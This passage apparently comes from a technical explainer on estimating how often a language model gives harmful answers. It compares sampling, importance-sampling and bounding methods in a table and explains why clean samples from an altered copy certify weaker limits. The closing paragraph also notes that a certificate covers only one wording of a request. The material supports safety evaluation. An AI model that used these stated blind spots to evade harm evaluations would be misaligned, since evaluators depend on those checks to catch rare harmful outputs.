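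| Angell and colleagues | Answer | The altered copy gives all the important kinds of harmful answer | Weights | Unbiased estimate | About 10⁻⁴ with a direct check, 5 × 10⁻¹² without |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answer | A graded score exists, and the runs are long enough | Texts only | Estimate with approximate interval | Orders of magnitude below what 4.2 million direct samples show |
| Eshra and colleagues | Mainly prompt | A graded score exists, and the artificial prompts are of interest | Outputs only | Estimate | About 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
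| Nazeri and colleagues | Answer | The judge is right about the answers found | Weights | Guaranteed lower bound | Bounds from about 10⁻³⁹ to 10⁻⁶ |

One harmful answer is enough to prove that the model can produce it. To prove that harmful answers are rare, the verifier has to account for the answers she hasn't seen, even if she samples from an altered copy of the model. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 for both the original and the copy, so if the copy gives some answers more often, it must give others less often. If the harmful answers are among those it gives less often, she will find them more slowly by sampling from the copy. So unless she assumes something about which answers are harmful, she can't certify a lower maximum rate of harmful answers from clean answers by the copy than from the same number of clean answers by the original.

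If an evaluator samples 1,000 answers from the original model and none are harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate of harmful answers, with 95% confidence. If 500 of those answers come from a copy instead, the evaluator can certify a limit of only 0.6% for the original, because the copy may never give the harmful answers that the original gives.

Nazeri and colleagues' sum could in principle also give an exact upper limit. If the verifier finds harmless answers with a total probability of 90%, at most 10% of answers can be harmful. This might be easy at first if the model nearly always refuses in the same few words. But to certify a rate of at most one in a million, the verifier would have to list harmless answers with a total probability of at least 99.9999%, and most of the probability left after the common answers is usually spread over an enormous number of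 different texts.

For the request with a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ and an upper bound of 4.9%, the bounds on the true rate differ by a factor of about 80,000. If users sent that prompt a million times, the expected number of harmful answers could be anywhere from less than one to nearly 49,000. To bring the upper bound down to the lower one with the same two-sided interval, the verifier would need about six million clean answers, or up to 800 million tokens instead of 1,000. The resulting certificate would cover only one wording of the request, and a different wording could have a rate millions of times higher.
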